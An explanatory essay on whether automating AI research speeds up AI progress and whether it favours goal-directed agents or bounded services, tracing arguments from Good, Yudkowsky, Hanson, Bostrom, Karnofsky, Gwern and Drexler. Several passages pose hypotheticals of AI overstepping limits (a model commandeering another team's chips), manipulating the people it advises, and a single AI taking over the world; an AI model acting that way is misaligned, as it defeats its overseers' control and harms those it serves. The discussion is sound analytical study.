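# Whether automated research speeds up AI progress, and what form of AI it favours

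## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI research and development, or AI research for short, is all the work that produces better artificial intelligence: ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and evaluation. AI systems now do a growing share of it. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI systems at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

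Better AI can do more research, which can in turn produce better AI. Recursive improvement is the broad name for this loop, whether it runs inside one system or across many people and programs. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the limiting case, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work.

Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only for a fully autonomous process, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). RSI in the first sense began years ago, since researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. The fully autonomous process has not begun, since Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system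 that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay of February 2026, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the term RSI for gains that strengthen a system's capacity to produce further gains. Under this definition, a program that tunes a model a hundred times without getting better at tuning does not qualify.

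The first question is whether automating research speeds up AI progress, and whether that speedup can reinforce itself. The second is whether such a speedup favours goal-directed agents or many bounded, task-specific systems.

Researchers can use the same general language model in different ways. One researcher calls it once to fix a faulty function in a program. A second gives it some chips and a day to work alone on improving a training recipe (the data, settings and schedule used to train a new model). A third runs fifty copies under a coordinator, also a copy of the model, which assigns tasks and collects the results. Any of these might speed up research, and in principle by the same amount. A laboratory whose staff made enough one-off calls could progress as fast as one that ran the fifty copies, without having any system that pursued an objective for more than a few minutes. So even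 a good measurement of speed does not establish what form the AI takes.

The two questions are still connected. If day-long agents turn out to produce more than one-off calls do, competition gives companies a reason to build them, but that claim needs its own evidence. Eric Drexler's 2019 services model describes research accelerating without a central agent, and in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he still holds that the gains will not come from a single intelligence improving itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, leaves open whether systems able to automate AI research will be narrowly optimised for that work or capable much more widely.

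### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a researcher has the idea that a model might learn more from the same text if the difficult passages came late in training. The researcher writes code to reorder the data, then runs a small experiment, training one small model on the old order and another on the new and comparing them. If the new order works better, the company combines it with other successful changes in a full-scale training run, which can occupy a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Staff then evaluate the finished model's abilities and safety, and the company decides whether to release it. Researchers often start using a new model in their own work before the public gets it, so the loop from research to model and back to research can be complete before release.

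Toner and colleagues divide the work into four levels, in roughly increasing order of difficulty for AI: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. The first two correspond roughly to the job of a research engineer and the last two to that of a research scientist. AI was already useful at the easier levels in mid-2025. One machine learning researcher at the workshop reported that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error), far more than he could have made himself.

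In the cycle above, AI can write the code, run the small experiment and propose ideas, though people still choose among the ideas. Evaluation is already partly automatic, since developers use language models at massive scale to grade the output of other models. AI can also launch the full-scale run, watch for crashes and find the faults, but the speed of the chips still limits how quickly the computation finishes. AI can do the testing that informs a release, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

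These steps help in interpreting claims about how much of the cycle AI has taken over. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. The Los Angeles Times explained that "leading" meant Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervised, so a person had still chosen the task.

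Under Amdahl's law, the steps that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If automation makes a share p of the cycle s times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If coding takes up half of the cycle, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the cycle about 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast coding would only double its speed. People accept this arithmetic but disagree about how p will change. Those who expect an explosion think AI will keep taking over the slow steps, so that p approaches 1. Sceptics reply that the steps AI automates first are unusually easy to specify and check, so early success is a poor guide to how well it will automate the rest. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other.

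### Progress from chips and progress from software

A new model can be better because its makers used more computing power or because they used it more effectively. One way to compare the two is to calculate how much computation it takes to reach a fixed training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data. If reordering the training text lets a model reach the old loss with half the computation, software efficiency has doubled, and the developer gains as much as it would from doubling the computation with the old training method.

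Automated research can speed up progress in algorithms more easily than progress in chips. A company can use a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. AI can also help to design a better chip, but then someone has to manufacture it, install it and supply it with power. This is why much of the argument about runaway progress concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips.

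It also means that a large speed-up in research can produce a modest one in AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* considers a case in which AI makes research three times as fast. It assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from software and that the rest continues at its usual pace. Overall progress would then be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 = 1.8 times as fast as normal. The essay then reduces the software acceleration by a quarter, because faster researchers would be short of computing power, which lowers the estimate to about 1.6. The result depends on the assumed share of progress that comes from software. If that share were half, the 1.8 would be 2.

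Computing power enters that calculation twice. Having more chips for training makes models better regardless of what researchers do. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and this experiment compute is an input to software progress. Hardware and software progress are therefore harder to separate in practice than in theory, because new chips may lead to a better algorithm.

### Three speeds

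Much confusion about automated research comes from treating one measure of speed as another. Coding speed is the easiest to observe. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve with AI's help in research than without it.

A model that fixes a function in one minute instead of sixty makes that piece of coding sixty times faster, but it doesn't make the researcher sixty times more useful, because most of their day goes on other work. Speed can also overstate value because people do more of a task when it takes less effort, including versions they would never have bothered with before. For this reason, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked about speed and value separately in its survey of 349 technical workers. It gives the example of a researcher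 who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, so the measured speed-up is large, but the project hardly needed it.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, connects all three speeds in one worked case. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa splits a researcher's output into code, C, and everything else, N, such as thinking and communication, and combines them in a standard economic formula known as Cobb-Douglas:

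Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If C grows eightfold and N stays the same, Y grows by a factor of 8^β, which is the researcher uplift. If β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa estimates the overall pace of research with a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which multiplies labour acceleration to the power 0.55 by growth in compute to the power 0.45. Holding compute fixed isolates AI's contribution. Eight times the code then means 2.83 times the useful work per researcher, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). For research to go twice as fast, each researcher would have to do about 3.5 times as much useful work.

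How far to trust the middle figure is debatable, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling. The figure depends little on how well code substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, extra code might go unused until researchers have time to think about it. But across a wide range of assumptions on this point, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91, because the eightfold figure already reflects how researchers chose to divide their time. The count of code is less reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is Kwa's rough guess, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4 and the uplift falls to around 2. Some help with work other than coding would raise the uplift again.

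The speeds also differ widely in practice. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in METR's later investigation of Anthropic, employees with the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

A progress multiplier needs a measure of progress, and two recur in this debate. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale, so that an AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet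 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

The other measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An eight-hour horizon refers to eight hours of human work, however long the model takes. AISI uses a stricter 80% success rate in its cybersecurity tests. It also cautions, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) reports, that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that they find hard.

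### Services, agents and goals

A service performs a bounded task on request and pursues nothing beyond it. An agent chooses a series of actions to bring about an outcome. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around particular outcomes, across situations and over time. Being a service or an agent is also a matter of degree, and the two categories overlap.

The single call to fix a function is close to a pure service, though the model may still make small choices of action, such as reading a second file or running a test before it answers. The day-long run involves many more choices. The model picks an experiment, reads the result, abandons one line and tries another, so it is plainly an agent. It may also be a service, if the request was only for a better recipe by tomorrow and the whole process stops then.

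What a system does when something gets in its way is a better test of goal-directedness than how long it runs. A simple program can run for days, working through ten thousand settings from a list, without choosing anything. Suppose the model has nearly used up its allotment of chips by noon. It might report the shortage and stop, or devise a smaller experiment that fits within what remains. If it instead takes idle chips that belong to another team, it is pursuing its goal strongly enough to override a limit that its users had set. Another test is whether the goal persists after the task ends. It does if the same model, asked next week to write documentation, bends that work towards a lower training loss.

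### Three levels of form

Whether "the system" is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. The narrowest boundary includes only the trained model. A wider one adds the scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The widest includes the whole assembly of models and people.

In the running example, the trained model is identical in all three cases. We can ask whether training has left the model with a tendency to pursue outcomes from one context to the next, and the answer is the same for a single call and a day-long run. The scaffold differs between the cases. A single call needs almost none, while the day-long run needs a program that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. The fifty copies need a further layer that divides the work. In every case, the assembly includes the people who chose the problem,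 pay for the chips and can end the run.

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) describes a project of this kind run by Anthropic. Agents worked for more than 800 cumulative hours on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The agents appear to work on their own if one looks only at the scaffold, but the assembly includes the people who set the problem.

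A system can be goal-directed at one level but not at another. Fifty copies of a model, each with narrow assignments that last no more than an hour, could together pursue a lower training loss for months. Conversely, a model with strong aims of its own might only answer single calls, which give it little opportunity to act on those aims.

Research can also improve one level without changing the others. The methods that Wu and colleagues survey include self-training, which changes the model, and changes to memory, skills and agent design, which can improve performance while the model stays the same. Faster research could therefore move the levels in different directions. For example, a company might train one very general model and use it in hundreds of narrow roles. People who expect AI to take the form of agents and people who expect it to take the form of services could both cite that company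 as evidence.

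## 1965 to 2018: self-improving agents and the case for tools

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on early computers and was among the first to argue that machines could speed up their own development. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Later writers usually quote the fuller version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which runs as follows:

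1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Such a machine could design better machines almost by definition, but it does not follow that there would be an explosion. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with an ability of 110, which designs one of 115, which designs one of 117.5, so that each gain is half the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Good's argument for an explosion also requires that the returns to design work not shrink faster than ability grows. If each machine designed one 10% more able than itself, the series would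 run 100, 110, 121, 133 and grow without limit. Its speed would still depend on how long each design took.

Good had given a reason to expect high returns in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. He based this on evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, with human forms appearing only in the last million. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. He guessed that these advances would come in 1978.

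### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about such an explosion in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson also expected thinking machines to make the economy grow much faster, but he found it hard to believe that a single AI could go from far below human ability to far above it in days or weeks and take over the world before anyone could respond.

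Yudkowsky argued that earlier progress had not changed the process that produced it. Natural selection produced human brains, but those brains did not improve natural selection. People then built up science using brains they could not redesign. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would improve its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which gives compound growth, instead of spending it and gaining the same amount each year. Mathematically, progress changes from a function of time, y = f(t), to a process whose rate depends on what the system has already achieved, dy/dt = f(y).

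Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to stall or to take off. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once, by perhaps 50%, but cannot then improve itself further. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules of thumb before it too stalled. Yudkowsky thought a more capable system would keep finding improvements that led to others. A steady, moderate pace would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he considered very unlikely.

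Hanson answered by imagining a company, UberTool, that used its tools to improve its tools and kept the results secret until it could dominate most industries. The closest real attempt he knew of was by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed this kind of mutual improvement in 1962. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its tools had not made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

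He expected the same of AI. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and had gone on to build Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense knowledge. If knowledge mattered that much, developers who shared standards could trade it and would outpace anyone working alone. Yudkowsky replied that AI designs varied too much for this. If two systems each learned what an apple was, neither could use the other's stored version of the concept.

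Neither historical argument settles much. Engelbart's tools helped people write, share and find documents, but people still did the thinking, so Amdahl's law would predict a modest gain even if a fuller loop could achieve much more. Yudkowsky's choice between stalling and taking off assumes that people develop an immature AI without any benefit from recursion until it can improve itself. But AI might take over research one step at a time, with people doing the rest. A system too weak to improve itself alone would then still speed up its successor's development, and the pace would rise gradually as AI became able to do more of the work. The supervised research that Anthropic reported in 2026 is closer to this than to either of Yudkowsky's outcomes.

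### Returns and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the dispute in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by using its improved abilities to improve itself again. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942, but warned against treating the comparison as evidence. A reactor's chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1.

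Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Output grew this slowly because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Delay matters in AI research too, because better algorithms can feed back into the work much sooner than better chips can.

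Yudkowsky describes three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further improvement takes exponentially more work, so w units of work yield a gain of only log(w). A thousand units would yield 6.908 (using natural logarithms), and adding that gain to the work would raise the result only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In the full explosion, an AI can quickly reinvest its gains in better algorithms and more hardware, and it comes to grow far faster than anything in human history.

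Yudkowsky favoured the explosion, mainly because of evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from earlier hominids to *Homo erectus*. He expected improvements to be easier for human engineers than for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. But engineers might still find the work getting harder, with the early steps very easy and the later ones only slightly easier than they were for evolution. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility but thought it improbable, because nobody had observed such a pattern. Evidence from evolution could not rule it out, and in 2013 no AI was doing enough research to provide a more direct test.

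He also showed that Good did not need to assume an AI that surpasses people at everything. An AI that is very good at computer science could start the process while remaining poor at, say, manipulating people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same issue as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from people or from the system itself. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

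Suppose all the effort comes from the system and grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even as the system gets smarter. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I² and would reach infinity in a finite time, so in practice it would grow until something else ran short.

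The ratio makes it clear that more effort is not enough for acceleration, since difficulty might rise just as fast. It is much less useful for forecasting, because intelligence has no agreed unit and one can fit almost any history of progress by choosing a suitable recalcitrance curve. Later economic models replaced these terms with quantities that researchers could try to estimate, and derived the condition for acceleration from them.

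### Whether the loop has to run inside one system

Good and Yudkowsky usually wrote about a single machine, but neither strictly required this. A machine that designs a better machine creates a successor, and Good's argument works just as well for a line of successors. Good had turned to self-improvement in 1962 because a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. He expected machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He did want there to be only one eventually, under United Nations control, but his reason was to prevent conflict between machines.

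Yudkowsky likewise used "agency" to cover well-coordinated groups, and asked whether a global population of AIs might sustain an explosion together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also argued that an explosion was possible, and did not assume that early AIs would be in one place. An explosion depends on the returns from the whole loop. If one program improves data, another improves chips and a third tests training methods, their combined work can speed up the next round even if none of them could improve itself.

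A single system matters for a different conclusion, that one project will leave all the others behind. That conclusion depends on whether the project's improvements spread. Yudkowsky pointed out that human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not cross between the species. China, however, was growing faster than Australia because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. An AI project is more likely to pull ahead if it has few rivals, keeps its research secret and uses a design that is hard to copy. Gains are more likely to spread if many projects have similar systems and sell or publish their improvements.

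Speed also affects whether there is a single winner. Yudkowsky gave the deliberately extreme example of a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, which would leave a rival almost no chance of finding it in time. If each gain takes months, competitors have time to copy it or find it themselves. Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner because he expected very high returns. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster through sharing, which had made him take Hanson's alternative more seriously.

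Even a single winner need not be strongly goal-directed. Yudkowsky's local scenario assumes a system that can grow onto more hardware while still pursuing coherent overall goals, but high returns alone would not make this assumption true.

### Karnofsky's tools

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a May 2012 essay about Yudkowsky's research organisation, proposed building AI as a tool instead of an agent. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time. He described an agent as a system that calculates which action would score best on some measure and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which displays a good route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable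 AI could work this way, and that people could use it with much less risk than an agent.

Yudkowsky replied the following month that route-finding was a misleading example, because travel time is a simple measure and a driver can easily understand a route. For a plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy, programmers would have to specify what counted as a good outcome. The people carrying out the plan might also be unable to foresee its effects, in which case their approval would offer little protection. A tool would also have to choose what to tell its users, which requires some model of how they will understand it.

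This problem is more serious when the advice is harder to check. In much of AI research, checking advice is more like checking a Google Maps route than checking a plan to reorganise an economy. If a tool recommends training on difficult passages last, a researcher can try it on a small model and measure the result without understanding why the tool suggested it. Advice that a new model is safe to release is much harder to verify, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear in any test. Tools could therefore speed up much of AI research before the problem that worried Yudkowsky became severe. Karnofsky still had to explain why developers would stop at tools if agents turned out to be more useful.

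### Gwern's two arguments for agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies would not limit themselves to tools. His economic argument is that companies using agents would outcompete those that insisted on tools, because an agent can act immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it.

This advantage varies greatly within AI research. Suppose a small experiment takes 10 minutes, and a person needs another 20 to look at the result and approve the next one. An agent could run 144 experiments in a day without approval, but only 48 with it, even if the person worked around the clock. For a training run that lasts a week, the same 20 minutes would add only about 0.2%. A mistake in the week-long run would also cost far more, so it makes sense to have someone check it. Competition therefore gives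 companies a much stronger reason to hand over the small experiments than to give up approval of the expensive run.

A person could reduce the delay by approving a hundred experiments each morning, but the system could not then adjust later experiments based on earlier results. Human review also becomes less worthwhile as AI improves, if the reviewer catches fewer mistakes and the time spent waiting becomes more valuable. The economic argument is therefore convincing where steps are quick, mistakes do little harm and each step depends on the last. Elsewhere, its strength depends on how much harm mistakes do and whether customers or governments insist on human approval.

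Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because learning itself involves choosing actions. A system can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, how to design its own network, when to consult an outside source and which experiment to run next. A system that makes these choices well should learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives data.

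A simple search shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose a training method works up to some unknown setting between 1 and 1,000, and fails above it. Finding the limit by trying settings at random could easily take hundreds of experiments. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten. Yet the rule for choosing the next test fits in a line or two of code and has no purpose beyond finding the limit. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's 2016 Go program, chose which moves to examine in a far more sophisticated way, but it too had no goal beyond the game it was playing.

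Gwern's learning argument is a strong case for systems that choose their own actions within a task, but a much weaker one for expecting goals that persist from one task to the next. The system that learns also does not have to make the choices, since a separate program could select its data. A defender of Gwern could reply that decisions about data, design and experiments affect one another, so one system trained to make them all should do better than several that each handle a part. That is plausible, but it is an engineering claim that has to be tested, and it does not follow from the general advantage of choosing.

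The process that produces an AI can also be more agent-like than the AI it produces. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network, by trial and error, to design others. It generated a design, received a score for how accurately the resulting network classified images, and used the score to improve its next design. The finished network only classified images. Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services relied on the same separation between the development process and its products.

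## 2019: Drexler's model of automated research without a central agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extended the separation between designer and product in Zoph and Le's experiment to all AI research. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued against the idea that an intelligence explosion would happen inside an "AGI agent". Such an agent would combine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across the full range of human tasks, with goals in the world and the ability to rewrite itself.

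In Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability comes from an expanding set of services. Each service performs a bounded task, and some develop new services. No single service can do everything an AGI agent could, but together they can.

### The argument from tasks

Drexler begins by assuming that advances in AI will make it possible to gradually automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that these advances will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research. Anyone who expects an AGI agent already accepts the assumption, because such an agent could by definition do every human task.

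AI research consists of different jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. A person or program can do one of these well without knowing much about the others. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for good training settings, better rules for how networks learn from their errors, and better network designs. People still had to define what each program searched through, and Drexler expected them to keep supplying the fundamental ideas for some time. But a narrow search program can help people test their ideas faster. If this leads to a better training algorithm, other researchers can use it to build better tools, including better search programs.

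This creates a feedback loop in which the products of research improve the tools of research, without any program modifying itself. The improvements spread across many teams and systems. Drexler points out that the AI research community already worked this way, with people doing most of the jobs.

Drexler calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion for two reasons. First, a self-improving agent would need all the same research functions, and its builders would also have to make them work together as one autonomous system. Second, an AI would have to become very good at AI development before it could make itself superhuman at everything else. Its makers would have that skill available before then and would have every reason to use it in their ordinary research, so any explosion would be under way before anyone had finished the agent.

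The deduction is valid, but it supports a conclusion about the form of AI better than one about the speed of progress. Drexler writes that the pace of development would have "no obvious limits", but acceleration would also require high enough returns to research, as in Good's argument. The timing argument depends on skill at AI development arriving separately from other skills. If a single training run produced both, there would be no period in which anyone could use one without the other.

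Drexler expects current trends to lead naturally to nearly complete automation of AI research. In his model, the set of services improves as a whole, although no single service improves itself. The blogger Scott Alexander mistook this for a prediction that people will remain essential to research. He wrote in *Book Review* (2019) that human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights, and that automating every part of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project".

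### Services that develop services

A generally intelligent system must be able to acquire new abilities. People do this within a single mind, but Drexler treats it as another service, which takes a description of a task and produces a system that can do it. This development service need not change in the process, and another service can develop a better version of it. Drexler describes the apparent regress of services developing services as "loopy, not infinite", because they can help to build one another.

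Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor, and handles the requests that fall there. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, it goes to a service that can train a new system for that kind of task. If that fails, it goes to a service that does fuller research and tries out new designs, training algorithms and data. These fallback services cover a wider range of tasks, but they need more resources and take longer the first time. The new service they build then fills the gap.

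Drexler thought a program could match tasks to services much as shopping sites recommend products. It would represent both as lists of numbers and look for the closest match. The shopping company Alibaba was already recommending products this way from billions of items. The algorithm it used could find 100 close matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds.

CAIS also separates developing a system from using it. Drexler illustrates this with a human expert who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve problems brilliantly, since learning and competence are different abilities. Software developers routinely make this separation by training a model, freezing it and distributing copies, which lets them test exactly what users will receive.

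Central development also lets systems pool their experience. If N self-driving cars send their data to one developer, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. If the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, the average car's chance of encountering that error is no more than about 1/N. A car that learned only from its own driving could not compete, so Drexler expects economic pressure to favour fixed, centrally developed products over individual systems that learn as they act.

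CAIS has room for many agents, such as self-driving cars. Drexler regards them as products of AI research that the research process itself does not need. He considers self-modifying agents with open-ended goals unnecessary.

### Commissioning a translation service

Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system takes text in one language, produces it in another, and stops at the end of the text. An ideal translator would know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but this knowledge would improve its translations without widening its task.

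Suppose a hospital wants to give patients their discharge instructions in Vietnamese. With the kinds of services that Drexler describes, the commission might go like this:

1. A consulting service takes the request in ordinary language and asks how quickly the hospital needs each translation and whether patient records may leave the building. It consults a model that predicts what people will object to, which indicates that a wrong dose matters far more than a clumsy sentence.
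2. A matching service looks for an existing product. It finds a general translator from English to Vietnamese and a medical translator from English to Spanish, but nothing that does this job well.
3. A development service adapts the general translator, using medical texts as extra training data. It trains several candidates within a fixed budget of computing time.
4. Separate testing services try to find faults in the candidates. One translates the output back into English and compares the doses, while another looks for a missing "not". Human translators check a sample, and the hospital decides whether the error rate is acceptable.
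5. The hospital receives a fixed version. A monitoring service collects corrections from staff, and the development service uses them to train a new version, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

The recursion comes from the development work. Suppose the development service finds a better way to reuse training data from another language. The method can go into a shared library, and another service can use it to build a better development service. The hospital's translator plays no part in this and does not need to improve itself.

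Its goal ends with each document, and the development service's goal ends with delivery. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation will make such systems more focused, because planning or modelling that does not help with the task wastes computing time. He compares this to vehicle design, where a competitive racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

The argument requires a score that penalises waste and unwanted side effects. For translation, developers can measure both quality and computing time fairly well. They would have more trouble when harm appears only months later, or when unwanted behaviour also raises the score.

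### How people's goals enter

Much of the earlier work on AI safety was about how to give one powerful agent a complete and correct account of human values. Drexler divides this problem into smaller ones. He thinks AI can develop better algorithms and training methods with little human guidance, because these are components that do not act on the world directly. Applications need much more guidance, but getting it is part of making a good product. For example, a developer who built a translator for a hospital without finding out what the hospital wanted would end up with a worse translator.

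Drexler also distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in research. They can participate by doing some of the work, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it for signs of danger. Participation can slow research down, but guidance and monitoring need not, since people can do both while the research continues. Full automation is therefore compatible with some human control, but Drexler leaves open what the monitors should look for and when they should intervene. If research moved too fast for people to follow, they would need AI to do much of the monitoring.

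For everyday judgements, Drexler proposes models that predict whether people would approve of an action. Developers could train them on news, fiction, law and advice columns, which contain vast numbers of actions and people's opinions of them. Other services could consult such a model before acting, and refer the action to a person when the model predicted concern but its prediction of approval was uncertain.

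Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's worry about how an advisory tool would choose what to tell its users. Suppose an adviser has two plans. Plan A is worth 100 if the client adopts it, and the client has a 40% chance of doing so. Plan B is worth 60 and has a 90% chance of being adopted. If training rewards the adviser for results, A scores 40 on average and B scores 54, so the adviser should recommend B. But it could score higher by misleading the client into accepting A. Drexler would instead score each plan as if the client were certain to adopt it. A then scores 100 and B scores 60, and the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

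This removes one incentive to manipulate, but developers have to choose to train advisers this way. Drexler warns that competition may favour advisers whose advice is appealing, just as it favours news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

### What Drexler predicts and what he recommends

Drexler presents CAIS as both a prediction and a recommendation. He predicts that AI research will become more automated step by step, and that highly capable services will come before comparable AGI agents. He also expects self-modifying agents to offer customers little that services could not. He thinks people will let AI make decisions that require speed, such as steering a car or launching a defensive missile, but will keep control of strategy. His reasons are that strategic decisions usually allow time for thought, and that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest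 excellent options for people to choose from.

Drexler recommends keeping development separate from use, building systems from parts that people can test, and having independent systems criticise one another's work. He thinks safety guidelines could start from these practices because many developers already follow them.

Drexler's predictions are easy to confuse with his recommendations, partly because he writes that services "will (or readily could)" come first. If companies build general agents first, that would disprove "will" but not necessarily "readily could". He thinks somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others prevent it, since many people want to and advanced services would make it easier. He hopes that by then the world will have security and advisory services capable of containing a dangerous agent.

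### Ngo on long-term planning

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agreed that AI services would surpass people in many ways before any single system surpassed them in every way. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far these services would converge on something like a single goal-directed agent. CAIS might therefore describe the first stage of AI development well but the most dangerous stage badly.

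Long projects show why separate services might come to resemble a single agent. Writing a ten-year plan for a spacecraft is a bounded task that a service could finish in an afternoon, but carrying out the plan is harder to divide. If a test fails in year three, the right response may depend on why the designers rejected another option in year one and how much money they will need in year six. A system that had followed the whole project could use all of this information, while separate services could use it only if one had recorded it and another could find it. Better shared records and a better coordinator would help, but they would also make the services more like one agent with a long-running aim.

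Drexler's best available reply is that human organisations already manage such projects. They employ specialists who each understand only part of the work, and coordinating those specialists is a separate job. People can also revise a long-term plan as circumstances change without handing it to one permanent planner.

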